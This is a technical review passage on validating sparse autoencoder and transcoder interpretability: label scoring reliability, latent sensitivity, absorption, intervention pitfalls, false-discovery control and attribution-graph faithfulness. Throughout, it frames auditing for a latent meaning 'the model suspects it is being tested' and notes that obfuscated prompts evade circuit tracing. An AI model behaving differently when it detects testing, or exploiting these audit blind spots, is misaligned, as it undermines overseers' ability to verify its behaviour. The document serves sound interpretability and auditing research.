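The automated labelling pipeline uses two language models, an explainer that writes the label and a scorer that uses it to predict the latent's activity on other texts. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four ways of scoring a label:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts the latent's value on every token, and the score is the correlation with the actual values.
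- Detection: the scorer predicts which texts activate the latent, and the score is an AUROC.
- Fuzzing: the scorer judges whether marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the latent.
- Purity: the scorer rates how well texts fit the label, and the score is high if the latent's highest values fall on texts that fit.

They scored latents from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B repeatedly, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. For each change they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC):

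ICC = variance between latents ÷ (variance between latents + variance within the same latent)

An ICC of 1 means that each latent gets the same score in every run, and an ICC of 0 means that a latent's score in one run gives no information about its score in the next. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
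|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Drawing different examples from the same collection was enough to change which latents ranked highest. On three of the four scores, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random lists would. Disagreement between collections could arise because a latent really does respond only to some kinds of text, but the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text.

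Average scores were much steadier. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections, which fits Chanin's finding that an SAE's average label accuracy barely changes between runs. A published average can therefore describe an SAE reliably even when the score of any particular latent is mostly noise. Averaging each latent's score over several draws reduces this noise, but by the standard formula for repeated measurements, detection would need about 14 draws to reach an ICC of 0.75 on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus.

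A wrong label can still get a stable, high score. Detection compares the latent's strongest examples with random texts, which is an easy test for a label that is too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) note in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that generated labels tend to be too broad. Suppose a latent responds to multiple-choice formatting but is labelled "the model suspects it is being tested". The label would score well because random web text rarely contains multiple-choice questions. A harder test would include near misses, such as a multiple-choice quiz that a user wrote for a party.

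*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) judges a latent from its activating texts, without using an explainer. This removes one source of noise, but anyone making a claim about deception or testing still needs a label.

### Latents that miss part of their concept

Labelling starts from texts on which the latent fired, so a good label score is weak evidence that the latent fires on all the texts it should. An auditor who treats a latent's inactivity as evidence that a concept is absent therefore needs to know the latent's sensitivity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines this as the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it.

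In one study, researchers gave a language model 15 texts that activated a given latent, without a label, and asked for ten more like them. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about one million latents, most of the latents they tested did well. But of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were activated by no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that were activated by no more than a fifth. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it.

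The 82 latents are only 6 percent of the interpretable ones, but the test excluded nearly 80 percent of the latents sampled from this SAE. The excluded latents either fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. A latent for suspicion of being tested could easily be among those excluded.

The method also can't reveal that a latent misses a certain kind of text if none of the examples are of that kind. The "living room" latent that Kantamneni and colleagues studied did not fire on the French phrase, but it could get a perfect sensitivity score if all 15 of its examples were in English. Finding such a gap requires texts labelled for the concept without using the latent.

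Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, separated the effect of dictionary size from that of the number of active latents. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether latents active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare latents, the average share that stayed active fell from 64.5 to 49.7 percent as the number of active latents per token rose from 32 to 128. Quadrupling the dictionary size made almost no difference.

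This happens because raising TopK's limit lets in latents that barely outrank their competitors, and a small change of wording can push them out again. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94 percent of cases, and those farthest from it in under 1 percent. Huang and colleagues tested dictionaries of up to 12,288 latents, so width may still matter in much larger ones. Their result also makes L0 harder to choose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents mix features when L0 is too low, but in Huang and colleagues' tests a higher L0 made rare latents less dependable while improving reconstruction.

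Absorption produces a more systematic gap. In the earlier example, a latent for coding benchmarks also carried the information that the prompt was a test, so the general latent for tests stayed at zero. Training encourages this arrangement because the sparsity penalty is lower with one active latent than with two.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) shows this in artificial data where a specific feature appears only alongside a more general one. The latent for the general feature stayed at zero whenever the specific feature was present, even though it had learned exactly the right direction. Comparing learned directions with the true features would therefore not have revealed the problem. In language models, a latent can miss cases for no obvious reason. *SAEBench* gives the example of one that fires on 95 percent of words starting with S but not on the rest.

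*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how researchers measure absorption. They train a linear probe for the concept on the original activations and find the cases that the probe classifies correctly but the main latents miss. They count a case as absorbed if another latent is active, has a direction similar to the probe's, and contributes strongly to the probe's score. An auditor could do the same with a probe for tests. Without this check, even an ablation can mislead, because removing a main latent that is already at zero changes nothing, even though the activation still contains the concept.

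### The study of supposed reasoning latents

Several groups have reported latents for reasoning, which they found by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested such latents in 22 combinations of network, layer and dataset.

In each combination, they selected the 100 latents whose highest values differed most between reasoning text and general web text. They then found the few tokens that activated each latent most strongly and inserted them into web text. If a latent represents reasoning, adding "wait" or "therefore" to text that contains no reasoning should not activate it. Yet the insertions raised the activity of 45 to 90 percent of the latents, depending on the combination, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the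 14 combinations in the main tables, 23 to 66 percent of the latents showed a large effect, meaning at least 0.8 standard deviations.

For the latents that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each latent detected and write counterexamples. A false positive was a text without reasoning that raised the latent above half its highest value on reasoning text. A false negative was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the meaning but left the latent below a twentieth of that value. This produced counterexamples for all 248 latents tested, and Gemini classified none of these latents as genuine reasoning latents. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

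Sparsity is one possible explanation. Suppose reasoning text adds two components to the activation, each of length 3. The first lies along a single direction for a recurring cue such as "wait". The second is spread evenly over 100 directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways, so each direction gets only 0.3. With an L1 penalty and λ = 2, even an SAE with the right dictionary sets every value below 1 to zero, so it keeps the cue and drops the second component, although both are equally long.

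Rejecting a latent over a handful of counterexamples is strict, because the latent could still respond to reasoning far more than to most other text. Running the same procedure on latents with well-established labels would show how many of them it rejects. The results also concern single latents, and Ma and colleagues note that a network may spread information about reasoning over many of them. Still, the tests are easy to adapt. An auditor could use them to check whether a latent labelled "the model suspects it is being tested" responds to the format or the purpose of a prompt, as Devbunova did for a probe.

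### Editing a latent while keeping the error

A label can correctly describe when a latent fires without describing what the network does with it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore also score labels by how well they describe the effect of changing a latent. They found that this method explains some latents that other scoring methods miss.

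Researchers ablate a latent by removing its contribution from the activation, and steer with it by adding a multiple of its direction. Both methods can leave the reconstruction error in place, as in the edit described earlier. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), researchers ablated sets of latents this way on tasks where a network learns a pattern from examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and architecture. The drop was larger than they would expect from ablating equally large sets of latents with similar activity.

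Splicing, by contrast, tests the whole reconstruction. An ablation can therefore be sound even if the network performs poorly with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in, and a good splicing result does not show what a particular latent does.

The difference matters most for small effects. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* studies a network that estimates the directions of neutrinos. The SAE has an explained variance of 0.994, but replacing the activation with its reconstruction still changed the estimated direction by 0.65 degrees on average. Removing the latent with the clearest label raised the average error by only 0.034 degrees. The researchers did not add the reconstruction error back, so an effect this small means little unless it is measured against the spliced network.

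### Why scores from ordinary text do not determine effects

Testing every latent by intervention is slow, so researchers usually pick latents using a score computed on ordinary text, such as the correlation between a latent's value and an output. Guo and colleagues show why, in general, no such score determines an intervention's effect.

Suppose a network's activations on all the available prompts are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and its outputs are 1, 2 and 3. The output may equal the first number, the first number plus five times the second, or the first number minus five times the second. Because the second number is always 0, any correlation, probe or average calculated from these prompts is the same in all three cases. But if a researcher adds the direction (0.6, 0.8) to an activation, the output changes by 0.6, 4.6 or −3.4, respectively.

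The general argument follows the same steps:

1. Prompts reveal how the output changes only along the differences between their activations.
2. An edit along a latent's direction can move the activation outside those differences.
3. For any vector z perpendicular to all the differences, adding z · (x − x₁) to the output, where x₁ is one of the observed activations, changes nothing on the observed prompts.
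4. This addition changes the average effect of an edit u by u · z, which can be any number, positive or negative.

Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most 11 prompts. As a result, almost all of a typical edit lay outside the differences observed within a group. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, but scores could still be misleading. For example, two numbers in the activation might always be equal, with the output depending only on the second. A probe on the first would then predict the output perfectly, even though changing the first would not affect the output.

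Someone with access to the network can avoid this problem by using the gradient of the output, which predicts the effect of a small edit in the same way as that of a small reconstruction error. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every latent at that layer. For example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that ranked first on a score from ordinary text barely changed this probability, while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

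The table gives the overall results for ten of the eleven tasks. The probes here predict the output from a latent's direction at the last token. The second column compares the gradient's and the probe's predictions for a unit of steering. The other columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output, excluding ablations that had no effect.

| Network | Gradient prediction as a share of the probe's (median) | Sign correct, gradient | Sign correct, probe |
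|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probes do worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. A probe that uses only the last token predicts no change for a latent that fires only on earlier tokens, and this happened for about a third of the selected latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma networks. Averaging over all positions fixed most of these cases, but the probes still overstated the effects.

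Gradients are also accurate only over a limited range. They predicted the effects of small steering steps almost exactly, and they still gave the right sign for nearly all latents when the step was as large as the latent's highest observed value. At five times that value, most predictions were off by more than half. Gradients are therefore good for choosing latents, but researchers still have to run the intervention they want to make a claim about.

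### Searching thousands of latents

When many latents are tested, some will pass by chance. Even if none of the 32,768 latents in an SAE were related to sentiment, testing each at the 5 percent level would produce about 1,638 false positives.

The simplest protection is to choose latents on one set of texts and test them on another. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) also fixed the firing thresholds and the size of each edit before the evaluation. But if researchers test many latents on the second set, some will again pass by luck. Statisticians therefore control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false.

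Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the labels. Enkhbayar trained a classifier on both and calculated, for each latent,

W = weight on the latent − weight on its knockoff

using absolute weights. A latent with no connection to the labels is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least some margin t therefore estimates how many have won by that margin through luck. The method selects every latent with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

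(1 + number with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This method selected 129 of the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M as related to the sentiment of film reviews. For 129 selections, the rule allows at most 11 latents to lose by the same margin.

The 10 percent limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so the share of false discoveries among these 129 could be higher. The limit also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but SAE latents are zero most of the time. The test measures associations in ordinary text, so the network might not use any of the 129. The test can also miss real associations, so its results don't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent carry no relevant signal.

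*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026 workshop) tests the effects of ablations instead. Researchers often keep adding prompts until a result looks significant, which breaks the guarantee behind ordinary p-values. Khera's test remains valid under this practice. It works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that ablating a latent makes no difference. If the hypothesis is true, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows 20-fold is at most 5 percent, whenever the researcher stops. Searching many latents requires stronger evidence for each one. With 89 candidates and six discoveries, the stake for each discovery must have grown about 297-fold.

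On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right person's name, Khera's method found six latents among 89 candidates, five of which have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs based on a normal distribution found none on the same data. This is one small benchmark, and the two methods test different hypotheses, but the result suggests that direct tests of effects need not be less powerful.

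Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides margins of error for any measure of effect that ranges from 0 to 1. These margins stay valid even if a researcher checks the results repeatedly. If a researcher decides in advance to run 738 interventions, a simple 95 percent margin is ±0.05. If the researcher may check the result after every intervention, the simplest valid margin after 738 is ±0.11. A refined version needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions in Asiaee's experiments. Asiaee also asks researchers to state which inputs and interventions the average covers, because changing either one changes the claim.

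### When rejecting fakes is not enough

Another safeguard is to check that a test rejects latents known to be meaningless. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows the limits of this check. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using separate texts for training, labelling and intervention. They labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented where the latent fired, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as usual. This criterion rejected all 16 fakes they tested, which were random directions, scrambled latents, noisy copies and almost inactive latents.

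But an accepted label did not guarantee that the latent had the matching effect. The researchers ablated the most strongly associated latents and counted a label as supported if the ablation harmed predictions of the labelled token significantly more than other predictions. Only 45 percent of 405 latents passed, compared with 0.5 percent of control latents that had similar activity but different labels. The labels therefore contain information about the latents' effects.

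Some latents may have failed because the test was not sensitive enough, so the researchers also ran it on directions from the gradient, which should affect the labelled token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90 percent of these directions but supported only 40 percent of the latents. Low sensitivity explains little of this gap unless the latents' effects are much weaker than those of the gradient directions. In Pythia-410M, many gradient directions had the wrong effect, so they could not validate the test. A second test, which activated latents where they were normally inactive, supported 65 percent of them, and 70 percent passed at least one of the two tests. A latent that fails one kind of intervention may still affect the network in another way.

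### What a successful intervention leaves open

An edit can change the output simply by pushing the activation outside its usual range. The neutrino network has a latent whose average value rises with the brightness of an event. Setting it to zero increased the error in the estimated direction by 15 degrees for bright events, far more than removing any of the latents with validated labels. Raising it above its natural value also increased the error, which was lowest when the latent was left alone. The network therefore works best with this latent near its usual value, and a higher value does not act as a signal that the event is brighter. The result of setting the latent to zero could, on its own, be mistaken for evidence that the network uses brightness to estimate direction, so researchers should test several values on both sides of the natural one.

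Ma and colleagues' steering results have a similar problem. They added three of the supposed reasoning latents to the activations of Gemma 3 12B at twice their highest observed value. For one latent, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6 percent, although the paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the edit probably damaged the network's answers in general. The drop is therefore poor evidence for or against the latent's role in reasoning. Using values that the latent takes on real texts is safer, although such a value can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation.

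A latent's effect also depends on which output researchers measure. In the neutrino network, latents for bright, clean events had almost no influence on the estimated direction. But when the researchers trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the error in that estimate, the second output did depend on these latents. Similarly, a latent that doesn't affect a language model's refusals may still affect other behavior, such as how carefully the model checks its work.

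An effect on the network's output also does not confirm a latent's label. For example, steering with a latent that detects the word "wait" can make a network write "wait" more often, which may make its output look more like reasoning. Guo and colleagues add that an edit's effect does not show whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, or the only mechanism behind it. To learn which latents work together and in what order, researchers have to trace a whole circuit and perturb its steps in the original network.

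## Checking circuits traced through a replacement model

SAEs are awkward for tracing circuits because each one describes activations at a single point in the network. At least one MLP lies between the latents at one layer and those at a later layer, and an SAE latent typically involves many of that MLP's neurons. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of an earlier latent on a later one depends on everything else in the activation.

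### Transcoders and the replacement model

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) avoids this problem by using transcoders, which imitate the MLP itself. Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder, a sparse set of latents and a decoder, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Each active latent adds a fixed direction, scaled by the latent's value, to the prediction, so researchers can calculate how much it raises or lowers a later latent. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear path from the transcoder's input to its output and reports a better trade-off between interpretability and lost performance.

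Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) × latent values at layer k

Cross-layer transcoders shorten circuits in which many layers repeat the same step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen latents, and cross-layer transcoders reduced these to latents at layer 1.

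The replacement model is the network with transcoder predictions in place of its MLP outputs. Running it is like splicing at every layer at once, so errors from early layers change the inputs to later ones. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and gave the same top token as the network on 50 percent of prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the network predicted the correct token with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement model's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent, with 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the error was 21.7 percent, with 235 of 30 million latents active per token.

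Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement on the top token for the smallest Qwen3 model, measured on the study's own prompts. The paper found no "extractive" circuit in that model and argues that the high agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason. But agreement on the top token only shows that the replacement model usually gives the same answer as the original, possibly through different computations.

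### Why the local replacement model always agrees

A replacement model that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining one particular prediction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with two changes:

- They add the transcoders' reconstruction errors back as constants, one for each layer and token.
- They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, and the numbers that normalisation layers divide by. Both keep the values they had in the network on that prompt.

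The local replacement model then matches every activation and output of the network exactly. It would do so however poor the transcoders were, because the added constants correct their errors. Suppose an MLP outputs a single number, which is 5 on the original prompt and would be 7 if someone changed an earlier latent.

| Stand-in | Prediction on the prompt | Added constant | Total on the prompt | Prediction after the change | Total after the change |
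|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good transcoder | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Transcoder that always predicts 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Both stand-ins match the network's output exactly on the prompt, as would a transcoder with random weights. Only the change shows that one of the two stand-ins has no connection between the earlier latent and the output.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible next tokens and the reconstruction errors. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another:

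edge = value of the source × weight from the source to the target

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the edges into a latent sum exactly to its value before the threshold. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can see what it affects but not where it came from.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote words with the right first letter, which lead to latents that promote "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes and group similar latents by hand. On another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

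### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both on a graph in which each edge weight is replaced with its absolute value and divided by the total entering the same node. The influence of a path is the product of its edge weights.

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through latents.
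- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

Take a graph with five nodes: a token, latents A and B, an error and the output.

| Receiving node | From the token | From A | From B | From the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | | | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | | 2 |
| Output | 0 | 3 | 6 | −1 |

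After division, A gets 0.75 of its input from the token and 0.25 from the error. B gets 0.5 from A and 0.5 from the error, and the output gets 0.3 from A, 0.6 from B and 0.1 from the error. The token reaches the output through A alone or through A and then B:

replacement = 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1. A's influence on the output is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and B's is also 0.6. Averaging over the three nodes that have inputs gives

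completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.75

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because a path with an error anywhere on it doesn't count. In a chain of five steps where each node gets 10 percent of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so long paths lower the replacement score most. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

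Zhuo and colleagues improved both scores for Qwen3-8B-Base with a new way of choosing active latents. Their cross-layer transcoder has a fixed total of 360 active latents per token, which training can divide among the 36 layers. The table compares it with three other cross-layer transcoders on the same 100 prompts.

| Method | Active latents per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
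| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, same number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

A better graph score does not always mean better reconstruction. The JumpReLU version has the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), the SAE with the best scores also had a slightly higher reconstruction error than another SAE.

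The average FVU also hides differences between layers. With the same number of latents in each layer, FVU exceeded 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and the new method lowered it there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. A traced circuit is therefore more likely to miss a step in the middle of the network than one would expect from the average.

Scores with the same name can measure different things. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the scores on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and graphs, are calculated from only the latents that a user has grouped. Ameisen and colleagues do not calculate a score for their simplified diagrams, which often leave out necessary but uninteresting latents. A high score for a full graph therefore does not guarantee that the simplified diagram explains as much.

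### When the important step is missing

An average score can also hide prompts on which the graph explains almost nothing. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords, and many of the letters in the request are scrambled and randomly capitalized. The model refuses, and latents related to refusal are active where its reply begins. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what activated the refusal latents.

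Ameisen and colleagues think this is unsurprising because the prompt is unlike typical text, on which transcoders do better. The limitation is serious for safety work, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose. An auditor should calculate the scores on the prompts the claim concerns and check how much of the influence on the critical tokens comes from errors.

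Frozen attention can hide a step even when there are few error nodes. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction but does not show why the model attended to that word. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When the model chose 1945 as the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that made B correct.

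Graphs also leave out inactive latents by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known people suppress latents that promote "can't answer". To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that the "can't answer" latents would otherwise have been active. The researcher can find such latents by comparing the prompt with a similar one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". An auditor could similarly compare tests with ordinary requests to find latents that are active in only one of the two.

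### A transcoder that memorises

Even a graph without errors can describe the wrong mechanism. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a stand-in uses the same mechanisms as the network, beyond giving the same outputs. The absolute-value layer on which Olah trained a transcoder shows the difference. Two neurons per number can compute it exactly:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On random inputs, most of whose numbers were zero, a transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons.

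Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5 percent of the training data. The latent that the transcoder learned for p adds

p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are learned numbers. The transcoder's latents for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer fired on p. This saves active latents, because p needs three of the ordinary ones but only one special one. Olah found that memorisation depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

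The problem appears in an example with λ = 1 and b = 2, using only the first three numbers. At p, the dot product is 3, so the special latent has a value of 1 and correctly returns (1, 1, 1). If the first number falls to 0.8, the layer returns (0.8, 1, 1). But the special latent also falls to 0.8, so the transcoder returns (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) if no other latent fires. A graph for p would contain no error from this layer, but it would show one latent that depends on all three numbers instead of three separate steps.

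Language data contain many repeated passages, such as software licences, so the same thing could happen in a real transcoder. The network may also have memorised such a passage, in which case a latent for it would be faithful.

### Matching Jacobians

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. In the example, the two Jacobians at p are

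layer: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

The reconstruction error at p is zero, but the Jacobians differ by 1 in six places. Olah therefore adds the squared difference between them to the training loss. Calculating full Jacobians would be very expensive, so he multiplies both by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average:

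penalty ∝ average of ‖J_layer v − J_transcoder v‖²

In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated. Olah calls the results very preliminary and describes one way training can defeat the penalty. A transcoder can learn latents with large weights and very negative biases (constants added before the ReLU). These latents affect the Jacobian but are barely active.

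A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's may not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian should have one large component for the feature and nine small ones for the rest. Olah regards the small ones as a side effect of superposition that a transcoder should not have to copy.

The Jacobians of real transcoders are far from matching those of their MLPs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treated each Jacobian as one long vector and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between a transcoder and its MLP at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The memorising latent in the example would score 0.58 on the same measure, although scores for 3 dimensions and for thousands are only roughly comparable.

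Almost all of this 0.3 came from latents that closely copied single neurons of the MLP. These latents alone reached about the same similarity as the whole transcoder, while the other latents together reached about 0.05. The copies also recurred more reliably across training runs. Two transcoders with about one million latents each, trained from different random starting weights, shared only about 22,000 latents, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons.

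Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement for the MLP by keeping only its most active neurons and training a linear correction to their output. It changed the network's predictions less than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but its reconstruction error (FVU) was much higher. Comparing the two by reconstruction error alone would therefore have favored transcoders, even though they preserved the predictions less well. Transcoders still had an advantage for narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases, which single neurons in these models hardly ever represented.

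The low similarity counts against reading most transcoder latents as steps in the MLP's computation, but it is not conclusive. Superposition may lower the similarity even for a good transcoder, and the Jacobian describes only small changes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes a more direct comparison in an artificial setting, where researchers know the directions the MLP writes. A transcoder with a normalised error of only 0.01 had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true directions, while an SAE with an error of 0.038 reached 0.465. Imitating the MLP's computation therefore helped, but did not fully recover the directions.

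### Steps that cross-layer transcoders skip

Cross-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful by turning a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small logical network. Suppose a network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes both XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder can instead learn first-layer latents for the combinations of a, b, c and d that make the whole expression true, and use them to write the answer directly into the second layer's output. It would then reconstruct that output perfectly without any second-layer latents.

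Sparsity encourages this shortcut, because a latent that is already active can write to later layers with little added sparsity penalty. The transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained has an average of 14.36 active latents at layer 16 but 0.90 at layer 36, where latents from earlier layers reconstruct part of the output. This distribution could still be faithful to the network, since the late layers may only amplify what earlier ones computed. But better graph scores cannot show whether it is, because skipping a step also shortens the path and can raise the replacement score.

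The shortcut matters for a claim such as "the network recognises a multiple-choice format, infers that it is in a test, and refuses for that reason". A graph might connect the format directly to refusal even if the network makes the inference. Comparing the graph with one from per-layer transcoders can reveal a disagreement, but only an experiment on the network can show which graph is right.

### How well graphs predict the effects of changes

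To check their graphs against the original network, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later latents in that network. The average rank correlation between these effects and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Influence also predicted a latent's effect on the output better than the latent's value or its direct edge did.

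They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the network, and compared how the activations changed in each. One layer later, the activation changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 36 percent (1 − 0.8²) of the squared change unexplained, even with the best possible scaling. The disagreement grew over further layers. The sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions, especially for larger dictionaries, possibly because the local replacement model freezes the normalisation.

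A graph is therefore better evidence for a connection between nearby layers than for a chain of connections across many layers. These comparisons also froze attention in both models, so they did not test effects that work by changing where the network attends.

Some of the agreement between a graph's predictions and the results of interventions is nearly automatic. Suppose a graph contains the path A → B → C → output. The edge from A to B is the effect of A's direction on B through fixed linear weights, so if attention stays frozen, lowering A must lower B by about the predicted amount. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether C and the output then change as predicted.

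The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "36+59=" passes this kind of test. It has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When researchers suppressed latents for the 6 in 36, the later latents for a sum ending in 5 also weakened, while latents for a sum near 92 hardly changed. The model answered 98 instead of 95.

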